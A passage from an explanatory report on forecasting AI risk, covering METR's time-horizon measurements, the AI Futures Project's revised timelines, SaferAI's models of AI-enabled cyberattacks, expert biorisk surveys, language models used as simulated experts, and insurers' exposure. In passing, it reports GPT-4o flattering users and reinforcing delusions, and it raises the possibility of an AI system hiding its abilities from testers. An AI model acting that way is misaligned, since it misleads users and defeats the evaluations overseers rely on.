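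In March METR corrected its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data is scarce. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. If horizons double every four months, a 20% drop is only about six weeks of progress.

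The bigger problem was that few tasks were still hard enough for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over 14 months of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. Hurricane modellers have the same trouble with 100-year storms. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she considered that much too low.

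In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a larger update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

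### Errors worth months and errors worth years

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will become dangerous when its horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year, and today's horizon is one hour. Reaching that threshold takes 11 doublings, which is 44 months if each doubling takes four months and 77 months if each takes seven. If every horizon on the chart is too low by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by only about five months at the four-month rate. An error in the growth rate therefore matters much more than an error in the level.

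*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's chart to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the trend mostly held up. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The check could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate recent growth.

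In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found a different problem in results from 228 tasks and 26 models. For an AI, a 30-minute task is barely harder than a two-minute one, but difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth on the chart may partly reflect the range of task lengths the models were moving through at the time.

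The most serious objection is that the chart measures the wrong work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecaster's date by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean the doubling time is also too short. Work inside a company is messier than METR's tests, so he is measuring something different, but that work is closer to what AI would have to do to transform research.

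A second index gives some support for the acceleration, though it shows a speedup more than twice as large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that scores on its combination of AI tests began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October.

### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland had reviewed Carlsmith's six steps. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because progress could be delayed by decades and could hardly come much sooner.

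One of their models extended METR's trend until AI became a "superhuman coder", which outperforms a company's best programmers, works much faster and runs in many copies. The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, and it allowed for each doubling of the time horizon to be quicker than the last, which forecasters call superexponential growth.

This last assumption has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then:

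5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

A forecast with such a curve barely depends on how good AI is today, because the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whatever its starting value. A model that begins with a one-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 34 months, and one that begins with a one-second horizon takes only 11 months longer. Under ordinary exponential growth, the second model would take almost five years longer than the first.

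In the *AI 2027* model, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a computational physicist's review of the equations and code, criticised the superexponential curve, among other things. The model's authors corrected some of the faults in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, also calls the curve's behaviour unjustified, and its author had set the chance of superexponential growth close to zero when experimenting with the code.

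The forecasters answer that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must go to infinity at some point. This is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend upwards one day, but the date depends on whether it is already bending and how sharply, which the argument does not establish.

### Five years from one new model

In December 2025 the forecasters, now working as the AI Futures Project, replaced the model. With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted the superhuman coder for December 2031, almost five years later than before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the delay.

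| Cause | Approximate delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| New settings, mostly for growth in the time horizon | 1 year | Partly new data |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates programming | 2 years | Structure, including a bug |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Revised projections |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year | Structure |

Changes to the model's structure accounted for about three years of the five-year shift. Only 0.6 years clearly came from new data, which showed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. The AI Futures Project agrees that its modelling changes mattered more than new evidence.

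In the old model, if AI doubled the rate of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The forecasters had not noticed that this ignored how good ideas become harder to find. The error overstated how useful partly capable AI systems would be to researchers, and fixing it accounted for at most about a year of the delay in the forecast.

A reader can accept some of these changes and reject others, as with RMS's 2011 release. Lifland had kept a margin for error, much like an insurer's loading. He expected the old model to contain mistakes, so his own median was 2030 when the model gave December 2028.

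New data can also move a forecast a lot, even when the model's structure stays the same. Researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 for AI that can do almost everything. With newer figures for computing power and software, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project.

### Three updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is now the "automated coder", which AI reaches when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The table shows two forecasters' median dates for this milestone.

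| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list the switch to METR's version 1.1 as their first reason for the April change. They also added results from three new AI models. These, along with a second look at the older data, led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

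The April update does not break down the shift by cause, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate. An 80% horizon of one hour, growing exponentially, would reach three working years in 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 months at the new one. Lowering the target to one working year cuts the 50 months to 44. By this estimate, the faster doubling time would account for about three-quarters of the change, and Kokotajlo's new target, which is purely a judgement, for the rest. The real model is more complicated, and METR's new tasks explain only part of the faster doubling time.

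By August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028.

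The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. The same calculation gives September 2027 if the true figure is 4 and May 2029 if it is 1.2.

Time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same three people chose the settings for each method and used the same model for everything else. Kokotajlo also based his doubling time for uplift partly on the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt.

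The third update followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After studying the company for 11 weeks, METR estimated that scores on an internal index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The 95% range was 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

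Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if progress has become 90% faster and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole research staff, in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

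This time new data moved the forecast, but the data came from a single report, and the 80% share of the acceleration attributed to AI was a guess. If AI caused only 40% of the acceleration, its effect would be 1.36 instead of 1.7. Outsiders also cannot check the report properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The forecasters then kept only the runs of the old model that matched the new estimate, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This is a doubtful use of a model that had just failed, because the runs that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 and are probably the safer guide.

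METR's work was the main source for the November forecast and one of the main sources for the April one. Cotra and Greenblatt also revised their forecasts because of METR's time horizons. If METR has systematically misjudged how fast AI is improving, all these forecasters have probably made the same mistake.

### Computing power that outsiders overestimated

Other forecasts share a different input, the computing power that companies use to train their models. Companies seldom publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates for his company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out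 that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more.

The correction most directly affects forecasts of how many models will fall under laws that apply above a certain amount of computing power. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Overestimates of training compute make such counts too high. They also hide the possibility that a model below a threshold is as capable as one above it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that developers now get much of a model's ability from methods that the usual accounting of compute leaves out.

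Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability use the same kind of figure less directly. A report that Cotra wrote in 2020, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, Epoch's GATE model and the AI Futures Model all work with effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Outsiders who overestimate the computing power used to train a model will underestimate how efficient its developer's software has become. Suppose the model's abilities suggest an effective compute of 12 units. If outsiders think the developer used 4 units of training compute, they will infer a software efficiency of 3, but if it used only 2 units, the efficiency was 6.

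If outsiders overestimated every year's models by the same factor, their growth rates would still be right and the forecast date would hardly change. If the overestimates grew over time, software has improved faster than they thought. A forecaster who expects a chip shortage to slow AI should then move the date earlier, because a shortage has less effect on progress that comes from software.

### From a date to a risk

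To turn a date into a probability of disaster, a forecaster also needs the chance that a dangerous system causes one after it arrives. If the disaster follows soon after arrival:

P(disaster by a given year) = P(arrival by that year) × P(disaster if it arrives)

Suppose the second term is 10% and a new model halves the chance that a dangerous system arrives by 2030.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
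| Arrival by 2030 | 50% | 25% |
| **Disaster by 2030** | 5% | 2.5% |
| Arrival by 2100 | 95% | 93% |
| **Disaster by 2100** | 9.5% | 9.3% |

The revision halves the estimated risk by 2030 but barely changes the estimated risk by 2100, so saying "AI risk has halved" is accurate only for the 2030 deadline.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published ranges as well as medians for when an automated coder will arrive. Lifland gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by January 2030, and Kokotajlo gave almost 90%. An automated coder is not necessarily dangerous, but if its arrival carried a 10% risk of disaster, the risk by January 2030 implied by Kokotajlo's forecast would be nearly 9%, and by Lifland's 5%. The risk implied by Lifland's forecast would also reach 9% by late 2070, because he gave a 90% chance of arrival by then.

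The 10% may also depend on when the system arrives. If researchers use extra years to make AI safer, so that a system arriving after 2030 carries a risk of only 5%, the risk by 2100 in the table falls from 7.25% to 5.9%. A delay could also raise the risk. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that if AI takes longer to automate research, companies will have so much computing power by then that progress afterwards could be extremely fast. We can't tell which effect is larger from a forecast of dates alone.

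### Who acted on the new dates

A.M. Best built RMS's hurricane forecast into its stress test within about two months of the Bermuda meeting. There is little evidence that anyone with similar power has acted on the AI Futures Project's revisions. Journalists did notice the revisions. 新智元 reported the November change within two days, and MIT Technology Review covered METR's new chart. The forecasters called on the industry to pause or slow down.

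AI companies were discussing a slowdown at the same time, but mostly in terms of their own measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee it and how they divide their computing power. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

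If companies adopted such limits, revising the measure could hold back a new AI model, much as revising a hurricane model could force an insurer to raise capital. The choice of measure would then matter a lot. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

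## Scenario models of AI misuse and the use of AI systems as forecasters

Scenario models, which trace one route from an AI ability to a loss, need so many expert judgements that modellers have begun using language models to estimate the numbers. The best AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as professionals, but language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

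### From a scenario to a yearly loss

One of the leading methods comes from SaferAI, the research organisation that also produced Touzet and colleagues' review of risk modelling. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the modelling into six steps.

Modellers first choose their scenarios. For cyberattacks, combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities. The SaferAI team kept nine, favouring attacks that are plausible and already common, so the method may miss attacks that only AI makes possible.

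Next, they split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of the attack.

In the third step, the modellers build a baseline without AI from past cases and crime data and send it to specialists for review. As a test, they gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. He was clearly reading critically, though planted errors may be easier to spot than genuine mistakes.

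The modellers then link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI. Experts estimate what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could complete every task up to a given difficulty. Estimates at about five levels of difficulty give a rough curve relating test score to risk, so the modellers can estimate the risk from a new AI system without consulting another panel of experts.

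Murray and colleagues collect the estimates with a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert investigates the question alone and writes down a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons at a workshop where superforecasters question them. Each expert then estimates again in private, and the modellers aggregate these second estimates. Letting experts state their own confidence is supposed to make them less overconfident.

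The last step is a simulation in which the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Modest increases in each factor can produce a large increase in the total, as these invented numbers show.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 | 20% |
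| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 6 | 20% |
| Chance of success | 4% | 5% | 25% |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1.1m | 10% |
| **Expected yearly loss** | $20m | $39.6m | 98% |

The spread of simulated results reflects how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. So although it looks like an exceedance curve, nobody can read a 100-year loss from it. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risk where rare, enormous attacks cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately.

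The method also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easy attacks should attract more criminals. Suppose there are equally likely to be 100 attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success, or 300, each with a 6% chance. The expected number of successes is 10 a year, but multiplying the average number of attacks (200) by the average chance of success (4%) gives only 8.

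### Results for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to the nine scenarios. They approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part each had to make about 50 estimates for just one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Some found it hard. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to play five experts.

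An earlier study by some of the same researchers gives the clearest figures. Experts estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing a piece of malicious software with AI's help, compared with a 25% chance without it. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compares the answers of two human panels with those of two simulated panels. The four estimates ran from about 27% to 34% for an AI system that can do only the easiest test task, and from 38% to 82% for one that can do the hardest. All four panels expected AI to help attackers, but their estimates of the increase at the top level ranged from 13 to 57 percentage points.

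In the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven and lowered it in two. Part of the reason for the two decreases was the language model's view that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The rest came from the shape of its estimates. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the mean as:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

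Suppose an attack without AI most likely causes $2 million of damage but could cause anything from $1 million to $27 million. The mean is $6 million. If an estimator puts the most likely damage with AI at $3 million, with a range of $2 million to $10 million, the mean falls to $4 million because the estimator has left out the worst cases, even though the most likely damage has risen.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree, a reasonable aim for a first attempt.

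### Forecasts of biological risk

Researchers have estimated AI's effect on biological risk in fewer steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

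| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 333 years |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 250 years |

The safeguards are stronger protections against misuse of AI models and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders. The experts think these would together remove about 90% of the increase.

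Superforecasters gave similar answers, whereas in the 2022 tournament the specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Differing worldviews probably cause less disagreement when a question covers one kind of event in one nearby year.

According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

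The estimate of 1.5% is a reason to ask the same experts again, now that they know the result, but it may not be the current yearly risk. Experts who thought this ability was years away may have imagined an AI system that was also much better at everything else. If o3 passed early because the test was easier than they supposed, its success is less alarming than they expected.

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were more pessimistic. Even with practical safety measures, they put the chance of catastrophes from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at more than 10% within about five years. By comparison, a yearly risk of 1.5% comes to about 7% over five years, and 0.4% comes to 2%. The two panels' estimates are hard to compare because the larger panel's threshold for deaths was ten times as high, but it also counted financial losses and other kinds of attacks.

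### Why language models now stand in for experts

A three-round panel of human experts usually takes three or four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and the experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. The AI systems a panel was asked about may be out of date by the time it finishes. One safety study of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years. Few people know both AI and cyberattacks well, and fewer know both AI and biology.

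Murray and colleagues therefore wrote profiles of five security experts with different backgrounds and had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each of them. In the ransomware scenario, they could compare its answers with those of the nine people. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by no more than 6% on average and 15% at most.

The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. These gaps multiply, so if each of three quantities is 55% lower, the total is about one-eleventh as large, even if the two groups' probabilities are identical. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts', and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

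Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's known success rate on a set of security tasks and asked simulated panels to estimate it from the other agents' results. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by about 5 percentage points on average, whereas guessing the other agents' average missed by 12 to 20. But most of this skill disappeared when the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the tests. The models had relied heavily on prior information about each AI system, and a modeller would have no such information to give them about a system that doesn't exist yet.

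On the malicious software question, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. A simulated panel can therefore be as close to a human panel as another human panel is. But Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI cyber study, and both papers use answers from the same nine ransomware experts, so they are not fully independent evidence for using simulated experts.

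AI systems have since become much better forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* extrapolates to the present from superforecasts last collected in 2024. Half of the questions on ForecastBench also come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the AI systems see a recent market price before they answer, so some of their accuracy comes from human forecasts.

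### Different models, the same mistakes

Equally skilled human professionals can correct each other if they make different mistakes, but language models do this much less because they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

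Some of that agreement has nothing to do with AI. A good examiner writes wrong answers that tempt people too, so models should agree more often than if they picked wrong answers at random. The more worrying result is that accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A modeller who picks the five most accurate models will therefore tend to pick five that make similar errors.

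A majority vote among AI models doesn't help much when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

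In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Under the formula for correlated forecasters, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, while human panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagree on many of the questions, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Even so, a user who treated agreement among all nine models as near-certainty would be badly misled.

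*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the largest correlation between AI models' forecasting errors. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

The contrast is probably exaggerated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who correctly give each of a hundred events a 30% chance will therefore have identical errors, a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. The human figures also come from other research, not from the same 568 questions.

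All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a better sign of shared error. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points. The three models were also much less accurate than Metaculus's human forecasters. Today's best systems have caught up with those forecasters, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the errors of more accurate models need not be more independent.

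Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than their movement towards the truth would explain. This is weak reassurance, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured. Metaculus's forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they may be less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

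### Ten simulated experts from one model

If the errors of three companies' models have a correlation of 0.77, the three together are about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1.3. Ten experts simulated by a single model should be even less informative. Spiro's figure of 0.77 is probably too high for this purpose, but studies of the simulated experts suggest a similar answer.

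An engineer and an intelligence analyst played by the same model are much more alike than a real engineer and a real analyst. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, those gaps shrank to 0.5 and 4.4 points. In the malicious software study, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the panel's average by only 2 to 3 points.

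In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts made the same mistake. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000). The question was about the amount, but four of the five experts in each of the two simulated panels multiplied the numbers and started from $165,000. The panels used models from different companies, but neither this nor the personas prevented the error. The wording was ambiguous, and when the researchers clarified it, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human experts' estimate.

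Kauk asked each language model the same question five times and found that a single answer was a fairly noisy guide to the model's usual answer, while the average of five was much more reliable. Averaging the answers of ten experts simulated by one model can also remove this noise, but it leaves the model's own bias, so the result is a more precise measure of one opinion.

Readers may mistake the narrow spread of a simulated panel's answers for certainty. To judge uncertainty, Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the spread of first-round answers and the gaps between base models instead. That is better, but it will still miss any error that all the models share.

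### What cheap forecasters make possible

People who favour AI forecasters can reply that human panels are small, slow and drawn from the same few circles, so they too provide few independent judgements. Modellers can also cheaply rerun a simulated panel with one thing changed. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of melting ice sheets with observations the original human panel had never seen, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. They also found the ransom mistake by reading the models' written reasoning. Florida's reviewers had no comparable way to examine RMS's 2005 hurricane panel.

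The main weakness of the estimates built on Carlsmith's six steps is that they share the same structure. AI systems could help with this too, because they can produce estimates with little effort. A modeller could have them draft fifty different chains of events that lead to the same disaster, assign probabilities to all of them and see how much the total changes. This would vary the structure, which having five personas fill in one diagram can't do.

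Modellers can also score AI forecasters on thousands of resolved questions, far more than any human panel would answer, and measure which ones make different mistakes. They could then build a panel of accurate models whose mistakes differ. Weighting the models' forecasts better afterwards is no substitute for choosing the panel this way. Kohli found that standard ways of weighting the nine judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the right answers.

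The questions must have resolved after the models' training ended, or a model may reproduce the outcome from its training data instead of forecasting it. Spiro suspected this for 27% of his questions. Modellers who want thousands of new questions will therefore have to wait until thousands more events have occurred.

### From short-run questions to rare disasters

A good record of forecasting next month's events is weak evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. Spiro, like many researchers, uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster gives it 0.1%, the error adds a penalty of (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to the expected score. Giving 60% to an event with a 50% chance adds 0.01, more than 120 times as much. An AI system could therefore top a leaderboard while being wrong by a factor of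 ten about the probability of every rare disaster. A logarithmic score penalizes such errors more heavily, but mainly when one of the rare events happens.

A disaster caused by AI would also have few precedents, unlike the events in most short-run questions. The simulated panels did worst when they had to extrapolate furthest from what was known. In the ice-sheet study, their estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts' median, and the two AI panels' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

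In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that human experts allowed for more extreme losses as the imagined AI became more capable. The simulated experts showed no such pattern, and their ranges were narrower throughout.

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction or disempowerment. The language models that Kauk questioned gave estimates clustered around 10%, and longer reasoning hardly changed them. About 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, and almost none named deliberate misuse, the kind of risk for which modellers have built the most detailed scenarios. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, or they may reproduce the views of worried researchers more faithfully. We can't determine which from a record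 of good forecasts about elections and company results.

### What modellers have not solved

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of unsolved problems, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is. The open questions include how to structure a risk model, how many scenarios it must cover, how to elicit estimates, how to judge the result and who should keep it up to date. Another is how to use several risk models together, which insurers have debated for years.

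Four of the paper's eleven authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so the people who built the method are admitting its gaps. They explain that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed.

Murray and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that all nine cyber models take AI's abilities from the same two benchmarks. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or if the system hides its abilities, every estimate will be too low. They expect that this possibility would matter more than any other source of uncertainty in a full model.

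The modellers also suggest ways to test their models. They could publish predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can complete every task in a benchmark, a certain type of attack will increase enough for security companies to notice. If that doesn't happen, the model is probably wrong. The modellers would still have to show that AI caused any increase, because criminals and defenders will have changed their methods in the meantime.

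## Insurers' first attempts to model AI catastrophe

Insurers already cover many of the losses that AI could cause, mostly without having meant to, but they have barely begun to model them. Two kinds of concentration make this harder. Thousands of companies depend on the same few AI systems, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers could also come to depend on the same few models of that risk, as they did with hurricanes, and would then misjudge it together. Reducing one kind of concentration does little to reduce the other. For example, even if businesses spread their work over fifty AI suppliers, their insurers might still all use one vendor's risk model.

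### One fault, thousands of claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses deploy. The research group GovAI hosts the report, which is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human oversight. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures such agents and so has a reason to present the risk as serious and insurable.

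Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim caused by AI. The average annual loss is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in only about 0.15% of years. If every claim comes from a fault in one AI model that all the customers use, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If half the customers use a second model with separate faults, the insurer pays $500 million about once in 50 years. The average loss is the same in all three cases, but the insurer needs very different amounts of capital.

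Real customers are less tightly linked than this. Trout and colleagues point out that each developer runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most companies building AI applications keep a backup supplier. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but much less when the model keeps running and gives bad answers, because nobody knows to switch. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions.

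Some shared causes of loss would also remain if companies switched suppliers. A court could widen liability for AI, criminals could find a weakness in software that nearly all agents use, or agents from different companies could react to one another in a chain, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Trout and colleagues know of no such event that has yet caused a major loss.

### What insurers cover and what they exclude

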